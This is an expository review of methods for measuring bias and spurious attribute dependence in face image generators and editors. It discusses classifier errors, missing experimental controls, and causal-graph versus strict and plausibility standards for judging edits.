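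Many newer generators also pass the prompt through a language model before generating the image. The language model follows hidden instructions, called a system prompt, on how to interpret and enrich the user's prompt. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) tested eight generators, including FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image. Four of the eight use a language model in this way. Adding one demographic word to an occupation increased the average skew in the attributes the prompt left unspecified. For example, "a female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair.

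The language model may add some of these attributes. When Park and colleagues converted the processed form of neutral prompts back into text, the text often contained gendered words that the user hadn't written. The demographics in this text matched those in the finished pictures 64% of the time. Removing the system prompt made gendered words much less common. If the language model turns "female engineer" into a description of a young blonde woman, the image generator may just be drawing that description. The user still sees the dependence, but retraining the image generator on different pictures might not remove it.

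Even words that seem close in meaning can have different effects. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) tested 27 generators, including GPT Image 2, Nano Banana Pro and Midjourney v8. Their prompts combined 14 ethnic or national terms with two sexes and eight occupations, and never mentioned looks. They scored the faces with models that predict how people would rate their attractiveness. On average, faces generated from prompts with "Nigerian" scored lower than those with "Black", and faces from prompts with "Mexican" scored lower than those with "Hispanic/Latino".

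Alvero and colleagues found that "White" faces scored higher than "Nigerian" faces on their two main measures in every generator. The scoring models might be biased towards White faces, so the researchers also applied them to photographs of real people. The gap between White and Black faces was 0.61 standard deviations in the generated pictures and 0.23 in the photographs on one measure, and 0.74 and 0.38 on the other. The generators therefore did more than reproduce the gap in those photographs, although they were trained on different ones. The effect of naming the sex is less clear, because the measures gave conflicting results on whether "female" faces scored higher.

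### Pairs from the same noise

Fixing the random noise allows a closer comparison, as it does for models with attribute inputs. In *Strike a POSE*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of pictures from the same starting noise, using prompts that differed only in "man" or "woman". They used four generators and 20 occupations, with 50 pairs for each combination in the main analysis.

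The women looked younger than the men in 79 of the 80 combinations of generator and occupation. The average gap ranged from 1.8 years in one generator to 9.1 years in PixArt-Σ, where female janitors looked 23.7 years younger than male janitors. In the other three generators, the gap was wider for better-paid occupations.

To find out how much of a gap comes from the occupation, Chakraborty and colleagues subtracted the gap in portraits with no occupation:

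gap due to the role = gap with the occupation − gap without it

If women looked 3 years younger than men in plain portraits and 7 years younger as lawyers (invented figures), naming the role would account for the extra 4 years. In the study, women looked younger even in plain portraits, so the link between "woman" and youth doesn't depend on naming a job. Differences in posture appeared only when the prompt named an occupation, with men more often shown working and women more often posing.

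Averages can hide such gaps if some run in opposite directions. Chakraborty and colleagues tried an existing correction method on Stable Diffusion 2.0, and their overall score for posture, activity and similar features fell from 0.42 to 0.02. But the method had reversed some of the gaps instead of removing them. The total size of the role-specific gaps, ignoring direction, had grown to 129% of the original.

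The two pictures can show different people and scenes even though they share the same noise. A diffusion model settles the layout early, and the difference in layout between the man's and woman's pictures reached about 80% of its final size within the first 11% to 25% of the steps. Starting with "man" and switching to "woman" once the layout has formed doesn't reliably solve this, because in three of the four generators, only 50% to 81% of the pictures then showed the requested sex.

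Chakraborty and colleagues had more success by averaging the model's predictions for "man" and "woman" during the early steps and using only the prediction for the requested word afterwards. At least 95% of the pictures then showed the requested sex, and the overall gap in posture, activity and similar features shrank by 79% to 97%. The age gap shrank by only 29% to 40%, which suggests that much of it arises after the generator has set the layout.

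## How much of a measured effect comes from the measuring tools?

Most of these tests use a classifier or another model to label the attributes in each picture, and if that model mislabels an attribute, the error looks just like a change in the face.

The hardest mistakes to notice are those that the classifier and the generator both learned from the same photographs. If CelebA's annotators marked most people with heavy make-up as young, a classifier trained on their labels can improve its predictions by treating make-up as a sign of youth. An invented classifier might use

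score for young = 2 × (smoothness of skin) + 0.5 × (make-up).

Suppose an edit adds one unit of make-up and leaves the skin alone. The youth score rises by 0.5, as it would if the edit had smoothed the skin by a quarter of a unit. The tester wrongly concludes that the generator makes people younger when it adds make-up. Testing more images would only make the estimate of 0.5 more precise.

The problem is worse if the same classifier was also used to choose the edit. InterFaceGAN uses a classifier's scores to determine the latent direction. With the invented classifier, the direction for "young" would include some make-up, and scoring the edited faces with that classifier would seem to confirm that the edit had worked.

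Some of the 0.5 may not be error, because these tests concern apparent age. If make-up makes a face look younger to people, the score should rise a little. The classifier is biased only to the extent that its score changes more than people's judgements do. To measure this bias, a tester can add make-up to photographs with ordinary image software, leaving the rest of the face unchanged, and compare how much the classifier's score and a group of people's age judgements change.

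### Attributes on a spectrum

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, examined how much measured shifts depend on the classifier. They trained generators on CelebA without labels or prompts and drew 10,000 faces at each stage of training. For each attribute, they then calculated

shift = |P(attribute in generated faces) − P(attribute in photographs)|,

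using the same classifier for both shares.

Using the classifier's own labels for the photographs as the baseline, instead of the annotators' labels, removes much of the classifier's error from the comparison. The classifier's published accuracy, precision and recall imply that it labels about 71% of the photographs in the comparison set young, whereas CelebA's annotators labelled 75% young. A perfect generator would therefore appear to produce nearly 4 percentage points too few young people against the annotators' baseline, but would show no shift against the classifier's. For glasses, both figures are about 7%, so the choice of baseline hardly matters.

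Even with this precaution, the average shift depended on the attribute. For attributes that are mostly either present or absent, such as glasses, hats, baldness and being male, it fell to 0.71 percentage points in the best version of the main diffusion model. For attributes that vary by degree, such as young, smiling, lipstick and heavy make-up, it never fell below 3.25 points. Sampling error was too small to explain the shifts, since random sets of 10,000 real photographs differed much less from the full comparison set.

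The explanation offered by Zhang and colleagues is that many faces lie close to the classifier's boundary between young and not young, while few lie close to the boundary for glasses. If every face's score drifts by a small amount δ, the share of faces that change label is roughly

δ × f(t),

where f(t) is the density of faces at the boundary t. With a drift of 0.3 and a density of 0.1, 3% of faces change label. With a density of 0.005, only 0.15% do, although the scores have moved just as far.

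The attributes were sorted into the two groups by this density, with a cut-off of 0.01. A uniform drift would therefore produce a gap between the groups in any generator, so the larger shift for "young" is only weak evidence that generators learn age less faithfully than glasses. Similarly, counting how many faces switch from young to old after an edit can exaggerate a small change. Attribute Dependency avoids this by using raw scores, but it doesn't remove a make-up bias in the scores themselves.

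A second classifier with a different architecture gave similar shifts, though five o'clock shadow, bangs and blond hair moved into the spectrum group. But both classifiers were trained on CelebA's labels, so they could easily share a mistaken link between make-up and youth. Zhang and colleagues also tried Llama 3.2-Vision, a general model that can answer questions about images, without training it on those labels. It matched the labels 77% of the time on average, and less than 70% of the time for "young" and "heavy make-up", while the main classifier averaged 92%. Llama may have misread the faces or applied a different standard from CelebA's annotators, and accuracy against CelebA's labels can't show which.

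*EEGFaceSem* (Ma, Davis and colleagues, 2026) used CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to check generated faces that a researcher had sorted by eye. Here too, age was the attribute CLIP measured least accurately. In random pairs of one male and one female face, the male face got the higher score for "male" 99.7% of the time. In pairs of one young and one old face, CLIP ranked the two correctly 81.6% of the time. It also gave the old faces an average probability of 69% of being young, so a tester who used a 50% cut-off would have counted many of them as young.

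### The image reader in the editor study

Gemini-2.5-Flash, which labeled the eight features for Nair and colleagues, matched the majority vote of four human annotators 79.65% of the time in a test on 300 images. It therefore differed from the majority on an average of about 1.6 of the eight features per image. Gemini-2.5-Pro did about equally well, at 79.26%, while GPT-4o agreed with the annotators 70.31% of the time and CLIP only 35.47%.

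Two kinds of disagreement between Gemini and the annotators account for about 30% of the total. Annotators marked hair as neither straight nor curly in 96 cases, such as slightly wavy hair or a buzz cut. Gemini agreed in only two of these cases and usually chose straight or curly instead. Annotators described 65 faces as looking left, and Gemini agreed on 13 of them.

The problem with labeling hair type could affect one of the study's most common patterns, in which a bob cut also straightened the hair. Gemini has to label slightly wavy hair as either curly or straight. A bob that barely changes the waves could therefore switch the label from curly to straight, much as a small change in a face can move it across the boundary for "young". This can't explain cases where tight curls disappear, but the published counts don't separate those cases from borderline ones.

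The 300 images also came from only 12 photographs, three from each combination of sex and skin tone, which is too few to tell whether Gemini makes more errors on some groups than others. It may make more errors on men, because they more often have the very short hair that it has difficulty classifying. Some of the extra changes that Nair and colleagues found for men, and especially for dark-skinned men, could then be Gemini's classification errors.

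### When errors cancel

Agreement of about 80% sounds too low for counting changes that occur in fewer than 30 of every 100 edits. What matters for the count, however, is whether Gemini makes the same error before and after the edit. These invented readings show the possibilities for one person's hair:

| Before the edit | After the edit | Gemini's two readings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavy | Wavy | Straight, straight | No change counted, correctly |
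| Wavy | Wavy | Curly, straight | False change |
| Wavy | Straight | Straight, straight | Real change missed |

A repeated error cancels if the feature stayed the same, and it can hide a change if the feature did not. Independent errors are much more damaging. Suppose each reading has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. An unedited feature appears to change if exactly one of its two readings is wrong, which has a probability of

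2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.039.

An edit aimed at one feature leaves seven others that should stay the same, so the expected number of false changes per edit is 7 × 0.039, or about 0.27. An editor that made no unrequested changes would therefore still be recorded as making about 27 per 100 edits. The study reports 11 average rates, one for each editor on each collection of photographs, and eight are lower than 27.

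The real rate of independent errors must therefore be below 2%. If all of Gemini's disagreements with people were independent errors, they would produce more than 200 false changes per 100 instructions, so most of them evidently repeat. Even so, an independent error rate of 1% would be enough to produce Nano Banana's entire average of 13.8 on CelebA.

The results give a rough upper limit on false changes. The lowest rate for any editor and type of edit is 8.5 per 100 instructions, for accessories added by Bagel-Edit. If false changes were equally common in all the tests, they could contribute at most 8.5 to any rate, which is still three-fifths of Nano Banana's average. But they may be more common after hair edits, which produce unusual colours and styles that are harder to classify.

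### The missing controls

One can measure false changes directly by having Gemini read the same unedited photograph twice and counting the differences, which would be zero for a perfect reader. The 300 test images include each of the 12 starting photographs five times, so if Gemini read every copy separately, its answers already provide a small version of this control. Nair and colleagues don't report that comparison.

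A second control should run the photograph through the editor without deliberately changing anything, much as a same-sex translation would for an image translator. If the processing alone blurred some stubble, Gemini might correctly classify the stubble as gone, even though the instruction didn't cause the change. If the editor is open, a tester can simply convert the photograph into the editor's internal code and back. Otherwise, the closest equivalent is to instruct the editor to leave the picture as it is.

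Nair and colleagues ran neither control for unrequested changes, but they did use unedited photographs to check their separate score for whether a face still looks like the same person. That score was almost identical for faces with and without glasses or hats (96.77 and 96.82 out of 100) and did not differ notably between demographic groups. These checks support their results on identity, but they don't show how many of the reported unrequested changes are false.

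Both controls have the same limitation. If Gemini treats a bob as a sign of straight hair, it will label an unedited photograph consistently but still report a false change in straightness when an edit adds a bob. People would have to look at the edited faces to detect this error.

### Blaming the wrong attribute

Some researchers do the reverse and use a generator to test a classifier. They alter one attribute of a face and check whether the classifier's output changes. If the generator also changes something else in the face, the classifier can look biased in a way it isn't.

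Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Bias with Generative Counterfactual Face Attribute Augmentation*, tested a smile classifier using a GAN, with both trained on CelebA. They found each latent direction from the latent codes of 800 photographs with an attribute and 800 without it, balanced for smiling and sex. They then shifted random codes one unit along each direction and recorded how often the classifier's prediction changed.

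| Direction | Smiling to not smiling | Not smiling to smiling |
|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | 1.7% | 16.3% |
| Heavy make-up | 1.6% | 12.4% |
| No beard | 0.8% | 11.8% |
| Goatee | 12.4% | 0.9% |
| Five o'clock shadow | 11.8% | 2.2% |
| Young | 7.0% | 2.6% |

The obvious interpretation is that the classifier associates make-up with smiling. But Denton and colleagues noticed that moving along the make-up direction sometimes also removed a beard or changed the length of the hair. The change in the classifier's score is then roughly

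effect of make-up × change in make-up + effect of beard × change in beard.

The "no beard" direction had nearly the same effect as make-up, so beards could account for part of the 12.4%. Even a classifier that ignored make-up could appear to respond to it.

On real photographs, the classifier wrongly detected a smile in 19.0% of unsmiling faces with heavy make-up and 12.3% of those without it. But people with and without heavy make-up also differ in how often they have beards, so, as with the edited faces, the difference may not be due to make-up.

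Denton and colleagues inspected the edited faces to check whether the mouth had moved. It appeared to stay the same when they edited make-up or age. But raising the cheekbones changed the expression considerably, and they concluded that they could learn nothing useful about the classifier's bias from this edit. They proposed using human raters in future work to separate the classifier's errors from the generator's.

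### Testing one classifier with another

Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, automated the search for unexpected changes by adding more classifiers. They convert a photograph into a code z with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and rebuild it. They then move the code in the direction that most quickly lowers the score of the classifier they want to test, until the score has fallen by 0.6 or starts to rise. A second classifier scores the rebuilt image before and after the move, which gives

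relative change = (change in second classifier's score) / (change in first classifier's score).

A value near 1 means the two scores fall together, and a value near 0 means the second hardly changes. Both pictures have been through the autoencoder, so the comparison includes the kind of re-encoded control that the editor study lacks.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method by deliberately biasing a smile classifier, adding 0.3 times the score for arched eyebrows to its score. In their example, the relative change for arched eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97, and the eyebrows in the edited picture visibly changed. The method can therefore detect a known dependence.

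An unplanned result is harder to interpret. The classifier for pointy noses was aligned with the one for rosy cheeks, which Cohen and colleagues consider a likely spurious correlation. The nose classifier might use cheek colour, the cheek classifier might use nose shape, or the autoencoder might be unable to change one without the other. Both classifiers might also respond to make-up, which Rezvan and colleagues identified as a possible common cause of the same two labels.

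Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that two classifiers that rely on the same spurious feature will appear aligned. This is a particular risk with their face classifiers, which differ only in their final-layer weights. Cohen and colleagues suggest using several classifiers for each attribute, trained on different datasets, so that their mistakes tend to average out. This would help less if the datasets all contained the same correlation, as collections of celebrity photographs well might.

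### Matched series labelled by people

In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) studied which attributes cause errors in classifiers that label faces male or female. They relied on people to choose and check the edits to the face images. They did not use a classifier to find their latent directions because its learned correlations would have carried over into the edits.

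Researchers had people label 5,000 faces from a StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ, then used the labels to fit a direction for each attribute. At first, shortening a person's hair also made the face look more masculine. Making the hair direction perpendicular to those for the other attributes removed this effect in their examples.

They then generated 1,000 matched series of eight faces, covering every combination of light or dark skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. People labelled all 8,000 finished images too. If an edit was meant to produce a woman but people saw a man, the face counted as male. Each image received five judgements per attribute. The whole project used about 520,000 judgements, which comes to roughly $6,200 at 1.2 cents each. The labelling took about ten hours.

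The second round of labels was necessary because the edits still had side effects. Lengthening a man's hair sometimes gave him a beard. Suppose long hair raises a classifier's error rate on clean-shaven men by 8 percentage points, but a beard cancels the increase. If the edit adds a beard to half the men, the measured effect of long hair is only 4 points. Balakrishnan and colleagues suspected something similar in their own results, where hair length mattered for women but hardly at all for men.

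With a label for every beard, a tester can estimate the two effects separately. A simple version fits

error = β₀ + β₁ · (long hair) + β₂ · (beard) + …,

where β₁ is the effect of long hair among faces with the same values for the other attributes. (They used a logistic version, because each error lies between 0 and 1.) It can't correct for anything that people didn't label. The researchers discovered too late that turning dark-skinned men into women tended to add earrings, which might have helped the classifiers to recognise those faces as female.

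The adjustment can also remove too much. If a tester wants to measure the total effect of making a face male, and beards are part of that effect, holding beards fixed will understate it. Before fitting the equation, the tester has to decide which changes belong to the edit.

The choice of method changed the conclusion about skin colour. On photographs of politicians, the classifiers made the most errors on dark-skinned women. In the matched series, skin colour had a negligible effect, while sex, hair length, facial hair, make-up and age had significant effects. Balakrishnan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to hair, because hair length and skin colour were correlated in the photographs. Adding dark-skinned women to the training data might therefore help less than adding short-haired women and long-haired men of every skin colour.

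Researchers could use the same labels to test the generator. Comparing people's judgements before and after each hair edit would show how often the edit added a beard, without relying on a classifier trained on CelebA. But people are biased too, and might judge a man to be older just because he is wearing glasses. Researchers could check whether the generator also aged his skin, as it did in Kabra and Balakrishnan's images, by covering the eye region in both the original and edited pictures and asking people for his age again.

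### Controls and the errors they detect

| Control | Error it detects |
|---|---|
| Read the same unedited picture twice | Random reading errors that look like changes |
| Pass the picture through the editor without requesting a change | Blurring, smoothing and other effects of processing |
| Paint the attribute onto a photograph by hand, or cover it in both pictures | A reader that treats one attribute as a sign of another |
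| Add a reader trained on different labels | Biases that come from a single set of annotators |
| Report raw scores as well as yes-or-no labels | Exaggerated changes in attributes with many borderline cases |
| Have people label edited pairs from every demographic group | Reading errors that are more common for some groups |
| Ask people to describe any other differences they notice | Side effects that are missing from the list, such as earrings |
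| Plant a side effect of known size | A test that misses real changes |

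## Should a good edit leave every other attribute unchanged?

Besides the strict and causal rules from the opening section, researchers also judge edits by how plausible the result is. That gives three standards:

- Under the strict standard, only the requested attribute may change. Nair and colleagues count unrequested changes this way, and Attribute Dependency treats all of them alike. Chen and colleagues call it the principle of "minimal change".
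- Under the graph standard, the requested attribute may also change its effects. The tester states these in advance in a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to each effect.
- Under the plausibility standard, the edited face must have a combination of attributes that the training data makes likely. It is common in work on counterfactual explanations, which are edited images that show what would change a classifier's decision. For example, *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) asked raters whether an edited face looked like an image that "could exist in the original dataset".

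### A bearded man becomes a woman

Suppose a tester asks a generator to edit an image of a middle-aged man with a beard so that it shows a woman. The table lists four possible results and how to judge each one using a graph with arrows from age and sex to beard and baldness.

| Result | Strict | Graph | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman with the same beard | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| A clean-shaven woman | Fail | Pass | Pass |
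| A clean-shaven woman with lipstick | Fail | Pass only if the tester adds an arrow from sex to lipstick | Pass |
| A clean-shaven woman with lipstick who looks ten years younger | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The strict and graph standards give opposite verdicts on the first two results. The last result is the kind of error that most tests in earlier sections are designed to detect. It passes the plausibility standard because men in CelebA are more likely than women to look old, so a younger face fits the data well.

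### Keeping the grey hair

Pan and Bareinboim reject the strict standard as a goal because it rules out the real effects that changing one attribute can have on others. If age affects hair colour, an editor that always keeps a person's grey hair when it changes their age makes a causal mistake.

Chen and colleagues describe minimal change as a causal principle, but Pearl's interventions keep only the other recipes and the noise terms fixed, so other attributes can change. For example, hair can turn grey when a tester sets age to old, because age is an input to the recipe for hair.

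To apply the strict standard, a tester must also list the "other" attributes. An editor can change apparent sex only by changing features such as the jaw, eyebrows or hair, so a tester who listed all of those would have to fail every edit of apparent sex.

The strict standard has the advantage of requiring no theory of what causes what. Two testers who disagree about biology can still agree that a beard disappeared, and a user who wants the beard removed can ask for a clean-shaven woman. Chen and colleagues also make the standard less severe by exempting implied changes. The strict count is most useful as a record of what changed, which testers can then judge using their own causal assumptions.

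### Selecting a moustache and setting one

Under the graph standard, the same face can be right for one request and wrong for another. *CausalGAN* (Kocaoglu, Snyder and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this with a two-part face generator. The first part produces nine of CelebA's labels, following a causal graph that the researchers drew, with arrows from male to moustache, baldness and lipstick, and from smiling to an open mouth. The second part generates a face to match the labels.

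There are two ways to get faces with moustaches from this generator. A user can generate many faces and select those with a moustache, nearly all of which will be men. Or the user can set the moustache label to yes and let the first part choose the other labels as usual. Sex comes before moustache in the graph, so the share of men stays at its ordinary level:

P(male given moustache) ≈ 1
P(male under do(moustache)) = P(male) = 0.42

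The second method therefore produces women with moustaches. They are recognisable in the published examples, although the generator saw none during training. Similarly, 48% of people in CelebA smile, compared with 76% of those with open mouths, but setting the mouth to open should leave the share who smile at 48%.

Setting sex to female, by contrast, also removes any moustache, because the moustache recipe takes sex as an input. A woman with a moustache is therefore a correct response to "add a moustache" but not to "make this person a woman".

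The 42% follows from the graph and is not a discovery about faces. The pictures test only whether the second part can draw a combination missing from its training data. Kocaoglu and colleagues prove their method correct only for cases where every combination of labels has some chance of occurring, so their theorem doesn't cover the women with moustaches.

Later editors follow the same logic. When a user sets the beard or baldness attribute, *Causally Steered Diffusion for Automated Video Counterfactual Generation* (2025) leaves age and gender out of the prompt, so the system can add a beard to a woman. The paper describes such videos as outside the training distribution, so they meet the graph standard but not the plausibility standard.

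### Adding a graph to a pretrained generator

Kocaoglu and colleagues had to train a new generator. *Causal-Adapter* (2026) instead adds a causal graph to Stable Diffusion 1.5 without changing the original model's weights. The graph is the one in the table above, with arrows from age and sex to beard and baldness.

The developers first use CelebA's labels to estimate how each attribute depends on its causes in the graph, if it has any. They then train a partial copy of the image model that runs beside the original and feeds the attributes into it. Each attribute also gets its own placeholder word in the prompt. A training penalty keeps these words distinct, so that the word for "beard" is less likely to also mean "male".

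An edit follows the same three steps as Pawlowski and colleagues' counterfactuals. The system finds the noise behind the photograph by running the diffusion model backwards. If the user sets sex to female, the recipes may remove a beard or restore hair before the model generates the face again.

Stable Diffusion receives both "female" and "no beard" as inputs, so it doesn't need to have learned that sex affects beards. A good result therefore shows that the system can carry out the graph's predictions, but not that Stable Diffusion had learned the same causal structure.

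The developers scored the edits by using classifiers to read the attributes of the finished faces and comparing the readings with the values the recipes had produced. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected.

| Attribute read | After setting age | After setting sex | After setting beard | After setting baldness |
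|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 58.5 | 89.9 | 94.0 | 89.4 |
| Sex | 99.6 | 99.9 | 74.5 | 92.5 |
| Beard | 99.7 | 96.1 | 52.1 | 98.1 |
| Baldness | 59.2 | 91.2 | 74.5 | 58.8 |

Causal-Adapter almost always succeeded in changing sex but was much less reliable on the other three requested changes. An earlier method, a hierarchical variational autoencoder, did better on age (65.4) and baldness (61.1) but worse on beards (44.1). Causal-Adapter's images were much more realistic than those of the three older methods in the comparison.

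The most revealing score is the 74.5 for sex after setting a beard. The graph has no arrow from beard to sex, so this edit should leave sex unchanged. The older methods scored between 92.0 and 99.4 here, but they also changed beards less successfully, which made a change in sex less likely. In a test on 400 faces, Causal-Adapter scored only 59.7 without its measures for separating attributes. In the published example, giving a woman a beard without these measures also made her face more masculine. With them, the result was a recognisable woman with a beard, which the developers count as a success.

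The same paper gives "only males can grow beards" as an example of a causal link, though some women do grow them. Under the graph standard, making a man female should usually remove his beard, but giving a woman a beard should leave her a woman.

### Commercial editors without the graph

The developers also compared Causal-Adapter with three general-purpose editors, which received text prompts instead of attribute values. The table shows how often a classifier found the requested change.

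| Attribute set | Causal-Adapter | Qwen-Image-Edit | FLUX.1 Kontext-dev | Nano Banana 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 72% | 62% | 34% | 44% |
| Sex | 100% | 90% | 46% | 68% |
| Beard | 80% | 92% | 88% | 86% |
| Baldness | 40% | 94% | 76% | 94% |

Causal-Adapter was best at changing age and sex, but worst at changing beards and baldness. Every percentage in the comparison is even, which suggests that each test used only about 50 faces. The standard error for a result near 50% would then be 7 percentage points, so the differences for beards could easily be chance, but the gap for baldness is too large for that.

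After beard edits, the classifier labeled sex correctly for only 48% of Causal-Adapter's faces and 36% to 50% of the other editors' faces. This could reflect a severe spurious dependence in all four systems, but it could also reflect errors by the classifier. If the edits gave every woman a beard and changed nothing else, and the classifier labeled everyone as a man, its accuracy would equal the share of men, which is 42% in CelebA. People would have to look at the faces to tell which explanation is right.

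The beard readings after changes of sex are also hard to interpret. They were correct for all of Nano Banana 2's faces, although it changed the sex of only 68% of them. Many of the faces probably had no beard and weren't supposed to gain one, so an editor could get a correct beard reading by leaving the face unchanged.

Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues (2026) proved in *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* that if two image models both produce exactly the attributes that the causal graph predicts, no score computed from those attributes can distinguish them. Differences in such scores therefore measure how often a model fails to produce the predicted attributes, and a model could score perfectly even if the graph were wrong.

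Setting an attribute to the value it already has should leave the photograph unchanged under both the strict and graph standards, so this check doesn't depend on the graph. In this check, Causal-Adapter scored 0.017 on a measure of visual difference where 0 means identical, and the best of the older methods scored 0.122.

### Whose graph?

The main weakness of the graph standard is that people can disagree about the arrows, and the training data often can't show which arrows are right. Kocaoglu and colleagues compared three graphs for the CelebA labels: their original, a version with arrows added to join every pair of labels, and the second graph with every arrow reversed. They measured the distance between the distribution of labels each model produced and the real one. It fell to nearly zero for the second and third graphs but levelled off at about 0.14 for the original, which left out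 some connections that exist in the data.

The reversed graph therefore fitted the labels better than the graph used for the published pictures. But in the reversed graph a moustache affects sex, so adding a moustache would make nearly everybody male. Kocaoglu (2019) remarked in *CausalGAN*, a talk on the same work, that getting the direction of the arrows right doesn't affect how well the networks fit.

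Learning the graph from labels doesn't remove the problem. Tan, Rajanala and colleagues (*Facial Counterfactual Generation via Causal Mask-Guided Editing*, 2026) ran causal-discovery software on CelebA's labels, then restricted each edit to the facial regions associated with direct causes of the target attribute. For "young", the resulting graph had an arrow from grey hair to youth, which is backwards, since dyeing someone's hair grey doesn't age them. The researchers avoided editing hair colour because they considered its role uncertain.

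Their account of double chins is also inconsistent. They include the double chin among the regions to edit for age in one place, but elsewhere they say they exclude it because a hidden common cause links it to age.

Restricting edits to the target's causes also reverses the usual standard for causal graphs, which allows an intervention to change the target's effects. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their method is "causally-constrained editing" and not formal counterfactual inference. When the target was smiling, their edits changed an average of 1.63 attributes, compared with 2.77 for the best competing method. Fewer changes count as better under the strict standard, but they don't show that the arrows in the learned graph are right.

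A tester who uses a graph can at least publish it, so that others can change an arrow and see which verdicts change. Causal-Adapter makes this fairly easy because a user can replace the graph without retraining the image model. Its developers tried a wrong graph on pictures of a pendulum, a light and their shadow, where the right answer is known from physics. When they moved the light, the error in the shadow's length was 0.104 with the wrong graph, 0.051 with the right one and 0.235 with no graph. No physical law gives the right answer for faces, so a verdict is more convincing if it holds under every graph that a reasonable critic might propose, few of which would include an arrow from a beard to a person's sex.

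### A beard that the model wouldn't draw

Under the plausibility standard, a bearded woman can be an error even when the user asked for one. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) tested such requests on CelebA. Its diffusion model contains a layer that estimates named attributes, such as smiling, from the partly denoised image. The rest of the network uses these estimates to build the image, so a user can change it by overwriting one of them. A mask limits the changes to the regions most relevant to the target.

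They compared this model with L-DVCE, a diffusion method that uses a separate classifier to steer the image. The table shows how often another classifier detected the requested attribute afterwards.

| Request | New method | L-DVCE |
|---|---|---|
| Make the person smile | 97.9% | 99.8% |
| Add a beard to a woman | 1.3% | 74.8% |

Oueslati and colleagues describe the 1.3% as the model "refusing" an edit that conflicts with its training data, and they criticise L-DVCE for pasting facial hair onto women. Kocaoglu and colleagues present very similar images as one of their main successes.

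Oueslati and colleagues attribute the model's failure to add beards to women to the rarity of bearded women in CelebA, but they don't test whether the mask or another part of the method also contributes. The model still changed the photographs when the beard didn't appear. The average pixel difference was 0.0182 for these failed edits, slightly more than the 0.0156 for the successful smile edits.

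This standard is a problem for testers because it preserves the correlation they are investigating, especially when that correlation is strong. In the thousand invented faces, 28% of people with glasses were young. Putting glasses on a young person would therefore produce a plausible face whether or not the person also aged, so a tester using this standard couldn't identify the ageing as an error. If almost everyone with glasses had been old, the aged face would have been the better edit by this standard.

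Oueslati and colleagues write that their edits are "strictly driven by the statistical biases and attribute correlations" in the data. When they edited images of women to show men, the model removed make-up but kept long hair, because CelebA includes some long-haired men.

The standard makes more sense for its intended purpose of explaining a classifier's decisions. A classifier can change its answer because of tiny alterations that mean nothing to people, and requiring a plausible image helps to exclude these. Testers of generators can keep that benefit by requiring only that the edited face look like a real photograph, without obvious defects that might confuse the classifier. The face doesn't need to have a common combination of attributes, since rare combinations are often the most informative ones to request.

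### Lipstick and custom

The link between sex and make-up is harder to judge than the link between sex and beards. It comes from custom rather than biology, but the custom exists outside CelebA, so the link isn't an accident of which photographs went into the dataset.

Researchers have treated changes in other attributes both as legitimate consequences of an edit and as signs of bias. Kocaoglu and colleagues drew an arrow from sex to lipstick in their causal graph, which makes lipstick a legitimate consequence of changing a man into a woman. Tan and colleagues treated the link between sex and heavy make-up as a bias, and scored their method as fairer when the two sexes had more similar rates of make-up. The difference between the rates was only slightly smaller with their method (0.015) than with the competing one (0.016). When make-up was the target, an average of 5.18 attributes changed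 under both methods, so the causal masks didn't reduce the number of attributes those edits changed.

Part of the disagreement comes from ambiguity in the request. "Make this man a woman" could mean giving the same person female features and leaving his grooming alone, in which case lipstick would be an unrequested change. It could also mean showing a woman who might have attended the same event and followed its customs. The edit could then add lipstick, but only as often as such women wear it.

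In CelebA, about 80% of women wear lipstick. This estimate follows from the 42% share of men and the correlation of −0.79 between the lipstick and male labels, if hardly any men wear lipstick. In Rahman and colleagues' test, the translator EGSDE added lipstick to 82% of faces, close to that rate. Under a graph with an arrow from sex to lipstick and no confounder, that result would be almost exactly right. But a model that copied the correlation in the photographs would produce the same result. Adding the arrow therefore changes how we judge the model without any new evidence about it. The 80% also applies to photographs of celebrities, not to women in general.

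The reverse edit is easier to judge. Under both the strict standard and Kocaoglu and colleagues' graph, putting lipstick on a man shouldn't make him look like a woman. Their generator also produces images of men wearing lipstick. A tester can therefore count a change of sex after a lipstick edit as an error without deciding whether the custom is legitimate.

To test the other direction, the tester can ask for a woman and then for a woman without lipstick. If the lipstick disappears and the face still looks female, the generator has learned lipstick as a default that users can override. If the face becomes more masculine or the lipstick stays, the generator can't separate wearing lipstick from being female.
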